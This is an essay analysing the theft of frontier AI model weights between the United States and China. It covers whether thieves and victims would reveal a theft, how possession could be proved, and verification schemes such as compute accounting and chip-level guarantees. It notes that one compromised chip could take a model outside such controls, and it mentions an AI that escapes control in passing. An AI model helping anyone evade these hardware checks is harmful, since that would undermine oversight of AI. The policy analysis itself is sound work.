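*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to AI, considers this commitment problem more important than private information. Whether open theft would be less dangerous than hidden theft depends on timing. If the thief has already got most of the benefit, the victim has little left to prevent. If the model is still speeding up the thief's research, the thief's power will keep growing, and a victim that learns of the theft will see a reason to act soon.

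European powers sometimes dealt with this problem by letting a rival make compensating gains. A thief cannot convincingly hand back a stolen model, because it can keep a copy. It could instead accept limits on its chips. These would reduce what it can do with the model, and outsiders could partly check them.

An open theft would not settle which state is stronger either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is hard to count and that existing tests of it are imprecise, so two governments may look at the same model and draw different conclusions about the balance of power. The victim of an open theft would know what the thief has, but the two could still disagree widely about what the thief can do with it.

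### The case for secrecy

An undetected theft provokes nobody, and it may stay undetected until it no longer matters. As a hypothetical example, if a rival eight months behind stole a model and the theft had a 5% chance of discovery each month, there would be about a 34% chance of discovery before the rival would have caught up on its own. Secrecy also limits what the thief can do. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, notes that armed forces often get poor results from secret weapons because they never practise with them under realistic conditions. A military hiding a stolen model would have to keep it to a small group, whereas after an open theft it could give the model to every headquarters.

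The calm is unreliable, however. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack has already compromised it. In the bargaining example, the victim demanded 60 because it had not noticed the theft.

Carson (2018) makes a better argument for secrecy in *Secret Wars*, a study of powerful states that took part covertly in foreign wars. Rival governments often found out and helped keep the secret. Winter-Levy (2019) describes a striking case in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*. In 1951 and 1952, American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet pilots were fighting American ones over North Korea every day, and the CIA estimated that up to 30,000 Russians were involved in the war. The American government didn't tell the public. Carson argues that hawks at home would have demanded retaliation if it had, and that by staying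 silent, each side showed the other that it wanted to keep the war limited.

Distillation alone has led to a House bill on "AI model theft" and calls for sanctions, so a president who announced the theft of model weights could expect much stronger pressure. Raising the theft privately with Beijing would give the president more time and more choices.

In H-Diplo | ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), reviewer John Schuessler writes that Carson's theory accounts for 12 of the 16 interventions Carson studied. Schuessler also suspects that the rivals kept quiet partly because they could tolerate losing these wars. Many American officials think the country cannot tolerate losing its lead in AI, so they may be less willing to stay silent about a theft. Another reviewer, Jessica Weeks, adds that voters in a democracy may punish a leader who hid a policy from them, even if they would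 have approved of it.

Korea is also weak evidence that undetected theft is less dangerous, because both governments knew who was flying the planes. It supports the narrower claim that a theft is less dangerous when both governments know about it and keep it from the public. That secret may be hard to keep today. Winter-Levy observes that satellite images, phones and amateur investigators now expose many covert operations. When a company's model weights are stolen, its engineers, its executives and any investigators it hires will probably know too.

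### What a thief would choose to reveal

The thief can strongly influence which of these situations arises. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes the choice states face over whether to reveal secret military capabilities. A weapon cannot deter a rival that doesn't know about it, but a rival that learns about it may find a way to defeat it. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines, and it kept this ability secret because the Soviets could respond by making their submarines quieter. A spy ring revealed the secret to Moscow, and the Americans needed years to recover part of the ability.

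Green and Long (2020) conclude in *Conceal or Reveal* that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could replace it and if the rival may struggle to counter it. The company cannot patch a stolen copy of its model, so the copy would remain almost as useful after the thief revealed it. But the company would probably then close the gap in its network that the thief had used, making further thefts harder. The victim state could also retaliate with sanctions, tighter chip controls or sabotage.

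The thief gains by revealing the theft if

D > F + R

where D is the value of deterring the victim, F is the value of the future thefts it would lose, and R is the cost of retaliation. Suppose D is 20 and R is 15, and the thief has a 40% chance of another theft worth 30, so that F is 12. It should keep quiet. If the company closes the gap in its network anyway, F falls to zero and the thief should reveal what it has. It should also do so if a crisis makes deterrence more valuable, which means that the victim might learn of the theft just when its leaders have least time to think.

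The thief has a third option. Holmes points out that a state can show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. According to Green and Long, the United States apparently did this in the 1980s, when it let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were hard to detect but fed them false technical details. Beijing could likewise demonstrate an impressive cyberattack on a test network without saying whose model had carried it out. This might deter Washington without a confession, but it would mislead American analysts in a new way. They would think Chinese researchers had developed the copied model themselves and expect them to build the next one just as quickly.

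A state without a stolen model has a reason to hint that it has one. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that a state can provoke its rivals into spending on defences against a capability they only partly understand. Such a bluff can also get a state attacked, as Saddam's deliberate ambiguity about his weapons showed.

### Proving possession and proving innocence

A thief could prove that it has a model without publishing the model. The victim would pick perhaps 1,000 random positions in its weight files and ask for the numbers stored there. A thief with a full copy could answer in seconds, and the answers would be useless to anyone else. Someone who had only 99% of the files, and could not guess the rest, would get all 1,000 right about once in 23,000 attempts. An intruder who was still inside the company's network could look up the numbers there, so correct answers would prove that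 the thief either has a copy or still has access, and both would be alarming. The test would not show how many chips the thief has or what it uses the model for.

An innocent state has no test that would prove it stole nothing, so proof can confirm a suspicion of theft but cannot dispel it. This weakens the case for openness, because most of the benefit of knowing the truth would come from cases in which no theft had happened.

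A rival's silence, like a weak search that finds nothing, is only weak evidence that no theft occurred. If the probability of theft is 20% and 30% of thieves would ever reveal themselves, silence lowers that probability only to about 15%.

### What victims keep to themselves

A victim that discovers a theft also has to decide whether to reveal it. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) is about such "disclosure dilemmas". If a government publishes its evidence that a rival broke the rules, the rival may work out where the evidence came from and cut off the source. If the government accuses the rival without publishing the evidence, the rival can deny it, and after Iraq many countries would hesitate to take American intelligence on trust.

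The harm done by disclosing intelligence depends on its source. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about it. Green and Long suggest that the administration could do this without losing much intelligence, because the Americans had other ways of listening and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive change to their communications. Revealing a company's own logs would also do little harm. Revealing what a spy inside a Chinese ministry had reported could expose the spy, who might be the only person able to tell Washington how Beijing was using the model. Thefts that a government learns about from its best sources are therefore the least likely to appear in the public record.

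A government can reduce the problem by giving its evidence confidentially to an international body. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) notes that states with advanced intelligence services often share what they learn with the international authorities that monitor nuclear programmes. AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency to receive and judge such evidence.

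### The four states of knowledge compared

| State of knowledge | Victim's estimate of the rival | Military planning | Risk of a crisis | Case that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected theft | Too low | The victim relies on a lead it has lost | Low until the victim overreaches or finds out | Soviet atomic spying before August 1949 |
| Suspected theft | Very uncertain | Cautious planners prepare for the worst, even if the rival is innocent | High for as long as the doubt lasts | Iraq in 2003 |
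| Theft known only to the victim | Accurate about what the thief took, if the evidence is good | The victim prepares but can't explain why | Moderate, because the thief may see the preparations as hostile | NSA tools left exposed in about 2013 |
| Open theft | Accurate about possession, uncertain about use | The victim prepares for a nearly equal rival | Highest just after disclosure, especially if the public knows | Loper's memorandum of 1950; the Korean air war, where only the public was unaware |

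Suspected theft is probably the most dangerous of the four. It can cause a build-up or an attack even when nothing was stolen, and neither government can easily end the suspicion. Undetected and open theft are harder to rank. Most of the danger from an open theft comes in the weeks after disclosure, when both governments at least know what they are arguing about. An undetected theft is safer if no serious confrontation occurs while the stolen model still matters, and more dangerous if one does. A theft that both governments know about but keep from the public may be the safest, as long as it stays secret. These judgements rest on a few cases involving other weapons, and none closely resembles the theft of a model.

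### Talks and verification

The United States and China can now at least raise a suspicion of theft in private. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue with Beijing on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. An incident channel is most useful when both governments want to stop the same thing, such as an AI system that has escaped control, whereas a government that has stolen a model wants to keep it. Neither a dialogue nor a channel in itself obliges Beijing to disclose what its spies have taken, or lets Americans inspect a Chinese data centre. But an American official could use the channel to present evidence of a theft before Congress or the press heard of it.

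Brundage suggested further steps in 2025, including mutual visits to research facilities and notice before major model releases. These would make ordinary progress easier to follow, but would cover only the models that companies or governments chose to declare.

For stronger assurance, he proposes accounting for computing power. A chip can carry out only so many calculations per second, so a country could show how it had used most of its chips and reduce the remainder, which he calls "dark compute", to an acceptable level. If a country accounted for 99% of a million advanced chips, the other 10,000 could still secretly run 625 copies of a stolen model that needed 16 chips per copy. The accounting could therefore rule out a hidden workforce of 50,000 copies, though not the theft itself. A planner could then prepare for a smaller worst case without knowing whether the rival had stolen anything.

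Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose building the checks into the chips. Each AI chip would carry a second processor that could prove to outsiders what the chip had done and block forbidden uses. If the two countries didn't trust a common design, each could supply one of two processors that had to agree. An international body would oversee production and take apart perhaps one finished device in a thousand. At that rate, inspectors would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices.

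A single compromised device would have only a one in a thousand chance of being detected, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that one such device may be enough to take a powerful model outside the system. They also expect small amounts of unregistered computing power to remain available. Their scheme could make future thefts harder and large secret projects riskier, but it could not reveal a copy that a state had made before the scheme began.

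Nuclear inspectors have a similar difficulty. Allison and Herzog explain that inspectors concentrate on enriched uranium and plutonium because the final assembly of a bomb can take place unnoticed in a small laboratory. This works because a state cannot build a bomb without the material. Counting chips gives weaker protection, because a state with very few chips can still run a stolen model. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, think traditional arms control suits AI badly because inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI. But a state hiding a stolen model would have good reason to run it on civilian machines.

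Preventing future thefts may be easier than proving that none has occurred. Brundage suggests that Washington and Beijing could agree on a minimum level of security for their most capable AI projects. Each might want the other to protect its models from terrorists and smaller states, just as each would rather the other kept its nuclear weapons secure. Better security would also give both governments less reason to suspect a theft. However, each would lose some chances to spy on the other.
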